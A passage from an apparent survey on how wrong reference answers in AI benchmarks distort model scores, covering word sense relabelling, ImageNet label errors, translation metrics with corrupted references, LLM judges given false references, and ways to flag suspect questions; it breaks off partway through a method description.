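A cleaner test changes the references but keeps the questions and the models' answers the same. Philippov, Salman and colleagues ran one on word sense disambiguation, in which a system picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence (*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, 2026). One sentence describes an ancient stone church standing amid the fields. The old label for "fields" was the sense of an extensive tract of level open land. Expert lexicographers changed it to the sense of cleared and usually enclosed land, which GPT-5.5 had also chosen.

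The researchers scored each system's answers to 4,861 items against the original labels, a 2022 revision by other researchers, and their own 2026 revision. ConSeC and SANDWiCH, at the bottom of the table, are older kinds of system that learn from human-labelled text.

| System | Original labels | 2022 revision | 2026 revision | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 | +10.2 |
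| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 | +9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 | +9.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.2 | 88.1 | 90.7 | +8.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 81.8 | 87.2 | 89.4 | +7.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 | +6.5 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 | +3.1 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 | −1.4 |

Among the language models, the loss grew with capability, from 6.5 points for GPT-4o-mini to 10.2 for GPT-5.5. SANDWiCH led every language model on the original labels but trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 10 points on the latest ones. ConSeC and Gemma 4 tied at 81.8% on the original labels, but Gemma 4 scored 4.5 points higher on the corrected ones.

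The 2026 revision changed 211 labels, or 4.3% of the items. Dividing each system's gain from that revision by 4.3% gives a_f − g, the difference between how often it chose the corrected label and how often it chose the old one on the changed items. This difference is about 88 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 39 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for ConSeC and −21 for SANDWiCH, which chose the old labels more often than the corrected ones.

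The supervised systems probably learned some of these mistakes from their training data. Philippov and colleagues had leading language models relabel the usual training text, then retrained three supervised systems on it. The systems improved by several points, even on test sets that kept their original labels.

The 2026 revision has a selection problem like the physics audit's. A panel of models built around GPT-5.5 chose which labels the lexicographers would review, so they were unlikely to see wrong labels that GPT-5.5 agreed with. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released after the panel finished, still gained 3.3 points from the revision. The 2022 revision predates all of these language models and shows a similar trend, with gains of 4.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 to 6.9 points for the three strongest models.

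This is the best evidence that the penalty grows with capability. However, it comes from a multiple-choice task in which each system picked from a list of senses. Free-text answers would leave more room for grader errors, and models would be less likely to match a wrong reference by chance.

### When stronger models repeat more errors

In image classification, stronger models have sometimes repeated more of the errors in the reference labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets. For ImageNet, the algorithm relied on predictions from the classifier ResNet-50. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged image and chose the original label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. For 1,428 ImageNet images, a majority chose the algorithm's suggestion.

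The researchers tested 34 classifiers on these images. NASNet-large is a much larger network than ResNet-18, and AlexNet is an older and weaker one.

| Classifier | Gave the wrong original label (g) | Gave the corrected label (a_f) | Difference (a_f − g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 46.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% | 60.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 75.9 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 47.9 |

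On the mislabelled images, NASNet-large ranked first of the 34 models when scored against the wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 went from last to first. These images made up 2.9% of the test after the researchers set aside images without an agreed label. The wrong labels therefore lowered NASNet-large's score by about 1.4 points and ResNet-18's by about 2.2, so the weaker model had the larger penalty.

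The effect was too small to change the overall ranking much. But the researchers calculated that if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original ones.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks may have learned systematic mistakes from ImageNet's training labels. Developers may also have tuned newer networks on the same images they used for testing. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Network size doesn't fully explain the results either, since AlexNet repeated more wrong labels than ResNet-18 and gave far fewer correct ones. Using ResNet-50 to flag the images and suggest labels may also have favoured similar networks, including ResNet-18.

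More recent classifiers can also lose and gain almost equally from wrong labels. Guo rescored 103 classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because an earlier classifier had failed on them. When Guo accepted the corrected labels but still gave credit for the original ones, the best classifier's score rose by 8.0 points. On the images that had a valid label, the gain was only 1.0 point once Guo stopped giving credit for wrong original labels. Of the classifier's answers, 26% of those first marked wrong were right, and 13% of those first marked right were wrong.

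Language models usually have less opportunity to learn a benchmark's mistakes, because developers don't normally train them on its answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) analysed the answers of 114 models to multiple-choice questions and to questions about which of several responses is best. For each question, they estimated how the chance of matching the reference changes as models become more capable. That chance usually approaches 1 when the reference is sound, but tends to stay close to the weakest models' rate when the reference is wrong. But GPT-5.4 decided which references were wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models, so it could have missed mistakes that strong models share.

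Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, trained to predict which response people will prefer. It matched 78% of the wrong references that Land and Bikel detected in preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data included 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, some of which may overlap with the benchmarks. Its developers may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to do well on those benchmarks. In either case, wrong references may have raised its score.

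On Humanity's Last Exam, g also varied between models. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired, higher-scoring models tended to match the original answer key more often, which helps explain why they did not gain more from the repairs than lower-scoring models did.

The direction of the bias depends on how a model became more capable. If it learned from sources that do not share the references' mistakes, its penalty should grow with its accuracy. But if it learned from the same annotators, the same misleading sources or the reference answers themselves, the penalty can shrink or turn into an advantage.

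### Measuring the loss directly

Evaluators can measure the penalty for their own models without estimating e, a_f and g separately:

1. Save every model's answers, and give all the models the same tools and number of attempts.
2. Draw a random sample of questions, including those that the models appeared to answer correctly.
3. Have experts establish the correct answer to each question without seeing the models' answers.
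4. Rescore the saved answers against the corrected references with the same grader.
5. For each model, count the answers that change from wrong to right and those that change from right to wrong. Subtract the second count from the first and divide by the number of questions.

Questions without a single correct answer should be reported separately, because rewriting them would require new answers from the models.

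Suppose an evaluator audits 400 questions. Correcting the references changes 34 of a strong model's answers from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, so its loss is 32/400, or 8 points. For a weaker model, the counts are 12 and four, for a loss of 2 points. The 95% intervals are about 5 to 11 points for the strong model and about 0 to 4 for the weak one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation for several models across a wide range of ability. This doesn't add to the experts' work, because the evaluator grades every model against the same corrected references.

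## How graders behave when the reference is wrong

The loss formula e(a_f − g) assumes that the grader always follows the reference, but real graders sometimes don't. When the reference is wrong, a grader can follow it, rejecting correct candidates and accepting those that repeat the mistake. It can also overrule the reference and grade by the source text or by what it learned in training.

A grader that follows a wrong reference helps models that make the same mistake, while a grader that overrules the reference helps models that agree with the grader. On the speculative decoding question from Humanity's Last Exam, for example, a judge that has learned the formula could overrule the wrong reference and mark correct answers as correct. But a judge can also overrule a correct reference. Suppose an evaluator changed the reference answer to the ampule question from "one hour" to "immediately".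 A judge that had learned "one hour" from the misleading slides might reject the new answer, which would help models that had learned from the same slides.

### Corrupting references on purpose

Kim and colleagues damaged good references to test how this affects translation metrics. They took 705 English segments with German, Chinese and Korean translations that people had post-edited, and corrupted the translations in seven ways. They used GPT-5.5 to flip negations and supply false names, and simple rules for the other corruptions. Native speakers then compared clean and corrupted versions of 300 segments per language and preferred the clean one 99.8% of the time.

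The researchers tested five metrics that use the reference (chrF, BERTScore and the trained metrics UniTE, xCOMET and MetricX-24) and three that don't (UniTE-QE, CometKiwi and MetricX-24-QE). Corrupting the reference can't change the scores of the last three, so they serve as a fixed baseline.

Let M(h, r) be a metric's score for candidate h against the clean reference r, and let r′ be the corrupted reference. Higher scores are better, and the candidate stays the same. The violation rate is the share of the N segments in which the candidate scores higher against the corrupted reference:

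ν = (number of segments with M(h, r) < M(h, r′)) / N

The robustness gap is the average drop in score:

Δ = average of [M(h, r) − M(h, r′)]

The table gives ν, with Δ in brackets. Each metric has its own scale, so gaps are comparable only within a column.

| Corruption | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos ("I ahve a book") | 0.00 (+19.7) | 0.00 (+0.094) | 0.01 (+0.741) | 0.02 (+0.326) | 0.01 (+8.10) |
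| Source words left in ("He bought ein Auto") | 0.01 (+25.5) | 0.00 (+0.100) | 0.00 (+0.959) | 0.01 (+0.368) | 0.01 (+9.56) |
| Translation into a third language | 0.00 (+40.0) | 0.00 (+0.060) | 0.04 (+0.490) | 0.12 (+0.176) | 0.14 (+0.78) |
| Neighbouring segment instead | 0.00 (+26.9) | 0.04 (+0.066) | 0.06 (+0.934) | 0.04 (+0.463) | 0.04 (+7.11) |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0.00 (+13.0) | 0.00 (+0.023) | 0.03 (+0.567) | 0.03 (+0.123) | 0.00 (+7.23) |
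| Negation flipped | 0.06 (+5.3) | 0.05 (+0.011) | 0.02 (+0.395) | 0.07 (+0.073) | 0.04 (+1.16) |
| Names swapped | 0.98 (−43.3) | 0.95 (−0.037) | 0.65 (−0.077) | 0.27 (+0.060) | 0.23 (+1.18) |

Kim and colleagues treat a low violation rate and a positive gap as signs of a robust metric, because they show that the metric reacts to damage in the reference. But the candidate hasn't changed, so a fair score shouldn't change either. chrF gives a sound translation 27 points less when the reference belongs to a different segment. On MetricX-24's scale, typos in the reference worsen the candidate's score by 8.1 points, more than a major translation error would. A violation rate near zero can therefore mean that the metric penalises candidates for errors in the reference.

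xCOMET and MetricX-24 tolerate references in a third language, which Kim and colleagues count as a weakness. This tolerance also has a benefit, because a multilingual metric can still use the meaning of such a reference, and the candidate keeps more of its score. But when the researchers ranked nine translation systems, third-language references still made each of the three trained metrics reverse the order of three or four of the 36 pairs.

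### Swapped names

False names were the only corruption that raised scores on average. chrF gave a higher score with the swapped reference in 98% of segments, and MetricX-24, the best of the five metrics, did so in 23%. Swapped names also reversed the ranking of six to eight of the 36 system pairs under chrF and one to three under MetricX-24, depending on the language. The only other corruption that reversed more than two pairs was using third-language references.

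The trained metrics did worst where the reference had few names to swap. xCOMET's violation rate was 0.38 in those segments, compared with 0.09 in the segments with the most names. Real references resemble the harder case, since 87% of the WMT reference segments with a marked name error had exactly one such error. In the three WMT datasets that label name errors separately, these errors made up 3% to 15% of all reference errors.

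The chrF result is suspicious, however. A good candidate usually contains the same names as the clean reference, so replacing those names in the reference should remove matching characters and lower the score. Instead, the score rose by 43 points on a 100-point scale. A published German example, in which the whole sentence changed and not just a name, suggests why. The clean reference reads "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden", and the swapped version reads "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden".

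If rewording brought many of the swapped references closer to the candidates, scores would rise whatever the names were. The rise also shrank from 49 points to 33 as the number of false names grew, which fits with rewording raising the score and each false name lowering it. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much the names matter. A cleaner version would change only the name.

### References with natural errors

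Kim and colleagues also studied naturally occurring errors. WMT's 2024 English–German data has two human references, so they scored one as a candidate against the other. They kept the 288 segments in which raters had found no error in the candidate. The reference was clean in 73 of these and flawed in 215.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings, clean reference | Correlation with human ratings, flawed reference |
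|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| xCOMET | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CometKiwi (reference-free) | 0.34 | 0.27 |

chrF's correlation changed sign. xCOMET's fell, but so did that of CometKiwi, which never sees the reference, so the flawed references probably didn't cause xCOMET's fall.

This is weak evidence because, with only 73 segments, a correlation of 0.14 is indistinguishable from zero. It's also unclear which human ratings the metrics were supposed to match. No candidate in the set had any marked errors, so the candidates' own MQM scores should all be the same, which would leave no variation for the metrics to correlate with. Kim and colleagues treat the test as support for the main experiment, not as a separate measurement.

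### Using a second score to find bad references

If a reference-based metric and its reference-free counterpart disagree about a candidate, the reference may be wrong. Kim and colleagues tested whether the size of this disagreement can be used to detect corrupted references. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted reference produces a larger disagreement than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

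The detector scored 0.85 to 0.88 on references with leftover source words or the wrong segment, but only 0.52 on swapped names when it used xCOMET. Evaluators can use it to find garbled or misaligned references, but it won't find a fluent reference with a false name, because the name barely changes xCOMET's score.

Combining the two scores doesn't solve this either. Averaging them leaves the violation rate unchanged, because the reference-free score is the same for both references and cancels out. Taking the lower score cut xCOMET's violation rate on swapped names from 0.38 to 0.21. But the lower score was the reference-free one in 55% to 80% of segments, so this method mostly works by ignoring the reference.

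Kim and colleagues suggest training metrics to check names against the source. To show that a model can learn this, they gave Qwen3.5-27B a source text and a corrupted reference, and asked it to translate. When the reference contained swapped names, the translations moved only 1.4 points further from the clean reference on a measure of word edits, compared with 23 to 25 points for the other six corruptions. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had discounted the false names. But a translation that copied the reference, including the false name, would also stay close to the clean reference. Counting the false names in the translations would show whether the model had discounted or copied them.

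### Giving judges a false reference

An LLM judge has learned the answers to many questions in training, so it is better able than a similarity metric to overrule a reference. Lee and colleagues measured how often judges do this. For each question, they kept the original reference and added a false one, then generated a sentence-long candidate to match each. In a plausible swap, the false answer resembled the true one. For example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. In a random swap, the false answer only had to be the same type of thing, so they replaced Buffon with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer.

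The judge graded both candidate answers against each reference using the SimpleQA grading prompt. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the reference, so with "Jens Lehmann" as the reference, the judge had to accept the Lehmann answer and reject the Buffon answer. The fall in accuracy after the reference was swapped shows how badly the judge fails to follow it.

The researchers tested 13 judges on four datasets. This table covers seven of the judges on SciQ, the set of science questions that produced the largest falls. "Accepts true" is how often the judge accepted the true answer despite the false reference, and "accepts false" is how often it accepted the answer that matched that reference.

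| Judge | Random swap: fall in accuracy (points) | Accepts true | Accepts false | Plausible swap: fall in accuracy (points) | Accepts true | Accepts false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 8% | 99% | 1.3 | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 25% | 94% | 3.5 | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 19% | 32% | 16.4 | 12% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 15% | 14% | 22.0 | 6% | 61% |
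| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 16% | 15% | 19.1 | 37% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.6 | 77% | 47% | 15.7 | 59% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 58% | 30% | 13.2 | 37% | 94% |

After a random swap, GPT-4o usually rejected both candidates, apparently because the true answer didn't match the reference and the matching answer was false. Its large fall therefore doesn't mean that it marked correct answers as correct. Grading this way removes the undeserved credit for repeating a wrong reference, but still gives no credit to models that answer correctly.

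Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to putting the truth above the reference, accepting 77% of true answers after a random swap. Some of this was leniency, since it accepted 31% of the plausible false answers even when given the correct reference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't make judges more faithful to the reference. Larger models were indeed no more faithful within the Llama and Qwen families, but some other kinds of improvement did help. GPT-5 lost no more than 3 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the standard one. If newer judges behave like GPT-5, they will almost always follow wrong references, and strong candidates will receive nearly the full penalty.

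How well a judge has learned a fact also matters. Accuracy fell more when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and it fell less for facts that change quickly. Lee and colleagues also took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answers as the false references. On these questions, swapping the references made almost no difference to accuracy. The judge seems to have followed the original references even though they contradicted its own answers, so a weakly learned answer may not be enough to make a judge overrule a reference.

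### Why better prompts don't fix this

Evaluators often try to prevent overruling in the prompt. One in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, instructs the judge not to rely on external knowledge. Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. These are the resulting falls in accuracy on SciQ, in points:

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
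| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction helped in both conditions, but most of the problem remained. Reasoning improved grading on plausible swaps but worsened it on random ones. In all 50 cases examined where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one after a random swap, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and rejected the candidate answer that matched the reference.

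Errors in real references are usually plausible, so the right-hand column is the better guide for most benchmarks. The prompt tests covered only GPT-4o, and GPT-5 followed the reference without a special prompt.

### When judges follow the wrong answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Labels* how following a wrong reference harms grading. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in maths, reasoning and finance, and had people label each answer for correctness. They then gave LLM judges different kinds of reference, including wrong ones that people made by editing correct references to reach a different final answer. The grading prompt stated that the reference was always correct.

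Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the results were:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by people | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

Judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none, mostly because they rejected correct answers. GPT-4o rarely overruled a wrong reference, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that it usually rejects true answers that contradict the reference. In one exception, the reference mixed up annuities and individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o listed the mistakes and accepted the correct answer.

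The experiment also shows why evaluators can't simply let judges rely on their own knowledge. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions it had answered wrongly, its kappa was 0.14 with its own answer as the reference and 0.80 with a human reference. On questions it had answered correctly, the figures were 0.78 and 0.86. A judge's knowledge is least reliable on hard questions, and hard tests can also contain the most wrong references, as the selection process behind Humanity's Last Exam shows.

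Judges can follow even a correct reference too closely. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges penalise valid solutions that differ from the reference, and that reasoning models are more prone to this. This is a drawback of the faithfulness to references that reasoning models showed in Lee and colleagues' test.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

A judge also has to recognise when two answers are equivalent, and a weak judge that fails at this can hide the effect of bad references. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems. A mathematician edited 647 of them and tagged 247 as unsuitable for matching against a final answer, because they asked for a proof or an estimate, needed an image, or had other defects. That left 4,181 problems.

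Two judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, then graded five models on those problems. *Omni-MATH* (2024) introduced the benchmark along with Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade answers to it, and reported that Omni-Judge ranked models exactly as GPT-4o did.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
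| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro moved from third place to first. The judges disagreed most on the hardest problems, where the differences between strong models should be most visible.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases where Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed about GPT-5's answers. They found a fault in the benchmark in 14 cases, including 11 wrong or incomplete references. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to recognise an equivalent expression. GPT-5 mini was wrong in about 12 of the 100 cases, nine of which involved a fault in the benchmark. Because it made far fewer matching errors than Omni-Judge, bad references and questions caused most of its errors. The sample can't show how often both judges followed the same wrong reference, because it contains only disagreements.

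One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 gave the full set, every pair with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), including (9, 2). GPT-5 mini followed its instruction to treat the reference as correct and rejected the answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, but for the wrong reasons.

Both judges also stuck to the reference when the question was defective. GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve 28 of the problems with missing images, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On another problem, GPT-5 gave an estimate that would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's rules, but it received no credit.

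### Should a judge overrule the reference?

Overruling can make scores fairer to strong models, but only if the judge rarely overrules a correct reference. Suppose a judge overrules a share w of the wrong references and grades by the true answer instead. It also overrules a share u of the correct references and grades by its own wrong answer, which the candidate matches with probability k. Then

loss = e(1 − w)(a_f − g) + (1 − e)u(a − k)

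Suppose a model is 90% accurate on all questions, 10% of references are wrong, and g and k are both 2%. If the judge always follows the reference, the loss is 8.8 points. If it overrules half of the wrong references and none of the correct ones, the loss is 4.4 points. But if it also overrules 5% of the correct references, the loss rises to 8.4 points. Correct references outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so a small error rate on them cancels most of the benefit of overruling the wrong ones.

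A judge should be able to overrule a wrong reference more safely with retrieved evidence than from memory. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested judges on 26 answers that people had found correct but that the reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In the same study, reference-based judging of 624 answers wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The imbalance was even greater in *LazyMem* (2026), where three experts audited 3,768 verdicts on LoCoMo, a benchmark for the long-term memory of AI agents. Of the 294 verdicts they reversed, 293 had wrongly rejected an answer. Retrieving facts is therefore most useful for checking rejected answers.

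Even a judge that overrules references accurately changes what the score means. If every verdict follows the reference, the score measures agreement with a fixed list of answers, and an evaluator who later corrects the list can work out exactly what changed. If the judge sometimes overrules the list, the score combines agreement with the references and agreement with the judge. Changing the judge can then change the score even if the candidate's answers stay the same, and the score may favour candidates that learned the same mistakes as the judge.

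For this reason, Lee and colleagues regard it as a failure whenever a judge overrules the reference. They add that some datasets use deliberately counterfactual references, and that accepted answers change over time. But under their standard, a judge also succeeds when it rejects a true answer for contradicting a false reference.

An evaluator can ask the judge for both a verdict against the reference and a separate note if the reference looks wrong. Krumdick and colleagues similarly told their human graders to grade as if the reference were correct and record any errors they found in it. The score stays reproducible, and experts can check the references that the judge flags.

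Before relying on either output, evaluators should run a small swapped-reference test on their own judge. A hundred questions with verified answers and plausible false alternatives are enough to show its main tendency. They should report how often the judge accepts each candidate under each reference, because a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish a judge that favours the truth from one that rejects everything. If a judge rejects both candidates when the reference is false, as GPT-4o often did, its verdicts on those questions measure neither agreement with the reference nor correctness.

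## Finding suspect references without re-checking them all

Having experts solve every question is the surest way to find wrong references, but few evaluators can afford it. Most already have saved answers from many models, and they can use patterns in those answers to decide which questions experts should review first.

The table below shows how five invented models answered six questions. A is the strongest model and E the weakest. A tick means the answer agreed with the reference. A letter means it did not, and models with the same letter in a column gave the same answer.

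| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | p | p |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | p | p | p |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | p | q | p | p |
| D | ✓ | p | q | r | ✓ | q |
| E | p | q | r | s | ✓ | r |
| A, B and C agree on a rejected answer | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Average score of A and B minus that of D and E | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Correlation with score on the other questions | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.53 | −0.87 | undefined |

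Q4 looks hard but sound, because only the best model solves it and the others give four different answers. Q5 looks suspicious on all three measures, and Q6 only on the first. Q1 looks normal, but its reference could still be wrong if A, B, C and D all share the mistake.

A gap between reference-based and reference-free scores can also reveal garbled references, and high confidence in a rejected answer may indicate that the reference is wrong.

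### Strong models agree on a different answer

To find questions like Q5 and Q6, an evaluator groups equivalent answers and flags a question if most strong models give the same rejected answer. Models are unlikely to reach the same wrong free-text answer by chance, so they are probably either right or making a shared mistake.

McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a simpler rule to check statistics exams before scoring 15 models on them. They reviewed any of the 73 multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of these had wrong answer keys, both in a 25-question high-school exam, and one of the keys listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models had not seen. Correcting the two keys could change a model's score on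 the high-school exam by up to eight percentage points.

This rule can miss a wrong key. If each of the 15 models had an independent 10% chance of choosing the wrong keyed option, there would be a 45% chance that at least two chose it, in which case nobody would review the question. Giving more weight to strong models helps. Land and Bikel ranked questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the reference, and GPT-5.4 judged the reference wrong in 91.5% of the top 200, compared with 73.5% when the ranking counted all 114 models equally.

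A rule that flags mostly wrong references can still miss most of the errors. In Guo's ImageNet study, most of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabelled, but these images accounted for only 3.8% of the set and about 21% of the wrong labels.

### Shared mistakes can look like a wrong key

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions, every readable answer was the same option, and it differed from the key. The researchers call these questions only candidates for review, because models often make the same mistake. When two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% or 27% when the answers were shuffled between questions.

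A panel of leading models is especially prone to this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more wrong answers when they were more accurate or came from the same developer. Two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97% of cases where both were wrong, compared with 33% expected by chance. So ten models from one company give much less evidence than ten from different companies.

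False alarms are more common on hard tests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers per medical question. On MedQA, all eight agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers disagreed with the key. On the harder MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers disagreed with the key. A rule that flags any reference contradicted by a unanimous answer would therefore flag 8% of MedQA and 23% of MedXpertQA. Even if 5% of MedXpertQA's references were wrong and the rule caught them all, 78% of its flags would be false alarms.

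Retrieved evidence can help experts decide which flags to check first. When the researchers showed the models evidence against their unanimous answer, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases where it had been wrong and in 3% to 6% of cases where it had been right. An answer that changes is therefore more likely to have been a shared mistake, but most wrong answers didn't change, so an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it was right.

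*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models unanimously contradicted the reference answer on 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. It attributes two of these cases to answer formatting and four to errors the models shared. In one of those four, the models answered 1900 kJ/mol and the reference was 11.44 kJ/g, which is the same quantity expressed per gram. If the question did not ask for a value per gram, the models were right and the reference is incomplete.

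Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Weaker models beat stronger ones

On Q5, the two weakest models match the reference and the three strongest do not, a pattern called score inversion. An evaluator can look for it by subtracting the weak models' average score on each question from the strong models' average and flagging the questions where the difference is negative.

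In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) used inversion to check a set of 57,750 engineering questions whose references GPT-5 Mini had written. Seven models answered more than 5,000 of the questions, and three LLM judges scored each answer against the reference from 1 to 5. Smaller models outscored the leading ones on fewer than 0.1% of questions, which the paper treats as an upper limit on the rate of systematic errors in the references.

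But many wrong references produce no inversion. An inversion requires the strong models to contradict the reference and the weak ones to repeat its mistake, which weak models will rarely do in free text. If 2% of the references were wrong and weak models repeated 3% of those errors, inversions would appear on at most 0.06% of questions, which is consistent with the result.

Strong models may also repeat the mistake. Naser and colleagues say that the models that wrote the references, those that answered the questions and those that judged the answers share no training pipeline. But GPT-5, which scored highest, comes from the same developer as GPT-5 Mini, so the two may share errors.

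The researchers also found that the leading models scored 3 or less on 1.7% of questions. This figure is not an upper limit either, because it misses any wrong reference that the leading models repeated. It also includes sound questions that were too hard for the models.

Naser and colleagues also argue that reference errors affect all models equally and so do not distort rankings. Under the loss formula e(a_f − g), this is true only if every model has the same gap between how often it gives the right answer on questions with wrong references and how often it repeats the wrong one. The word sense study by Philippov and colleagues showed that this gap can vary widely between systems. The inversion test also contradicts the argument, because it can work only if wrong references lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones.

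The ERI ranking could be mostly right if few references are wrong. In the most extreme case, one model would lose four points on every question with a wrong reference and another would gain four. If 1.7% of references were wrong, this would change the gap between the two models' averages by 0.14 points. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.17 points, so it would stay in first place. But Claude Sonnet 4 leads DeepSeek V3.1 by only 0.01 points, and Mistral 7B leads Llama 3.3 70B by 0.06, so either pair could swap places. If 5% of references were wrong, the gap could change by 0.4 points, and even first place would be uncertain.

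Land and Bikel use a more sensitive form of inversion that looks at all the models, not just the strongest and weakest. They model the chance that a model matches the reference as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The weakest models match the reference with probability c and the strongest with probability d. Land and Bikel fit the curve twice for each question, once with d = 1, so that stronger models match the reference more often, and once with d = 0, so that they match it less often. Land and Bikel flag the question if the second curve fits better.

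GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong references. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong reference or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But with about 18,000 unflagged questions, that 3% amounts to roughly 550 faulty questions, so the flags, which caught about 710, found only a little more than half of the total. Before fitting the curves, the researchers also set aside 1,685 questions on which all the generative models gave the same answer, because these cannot show a trend. Evaluators need the consensus signal to find wrong references among those.

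### Correlations between questions

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Stanford, finds suspicious questions from correlations alone, without comparing the text of the answers. The method has four steps:

1. Record a 1 for each answer that the grader accepted and a 0 for each that it rejected. The researchers used public results from 40 to 91 models per benchmark.
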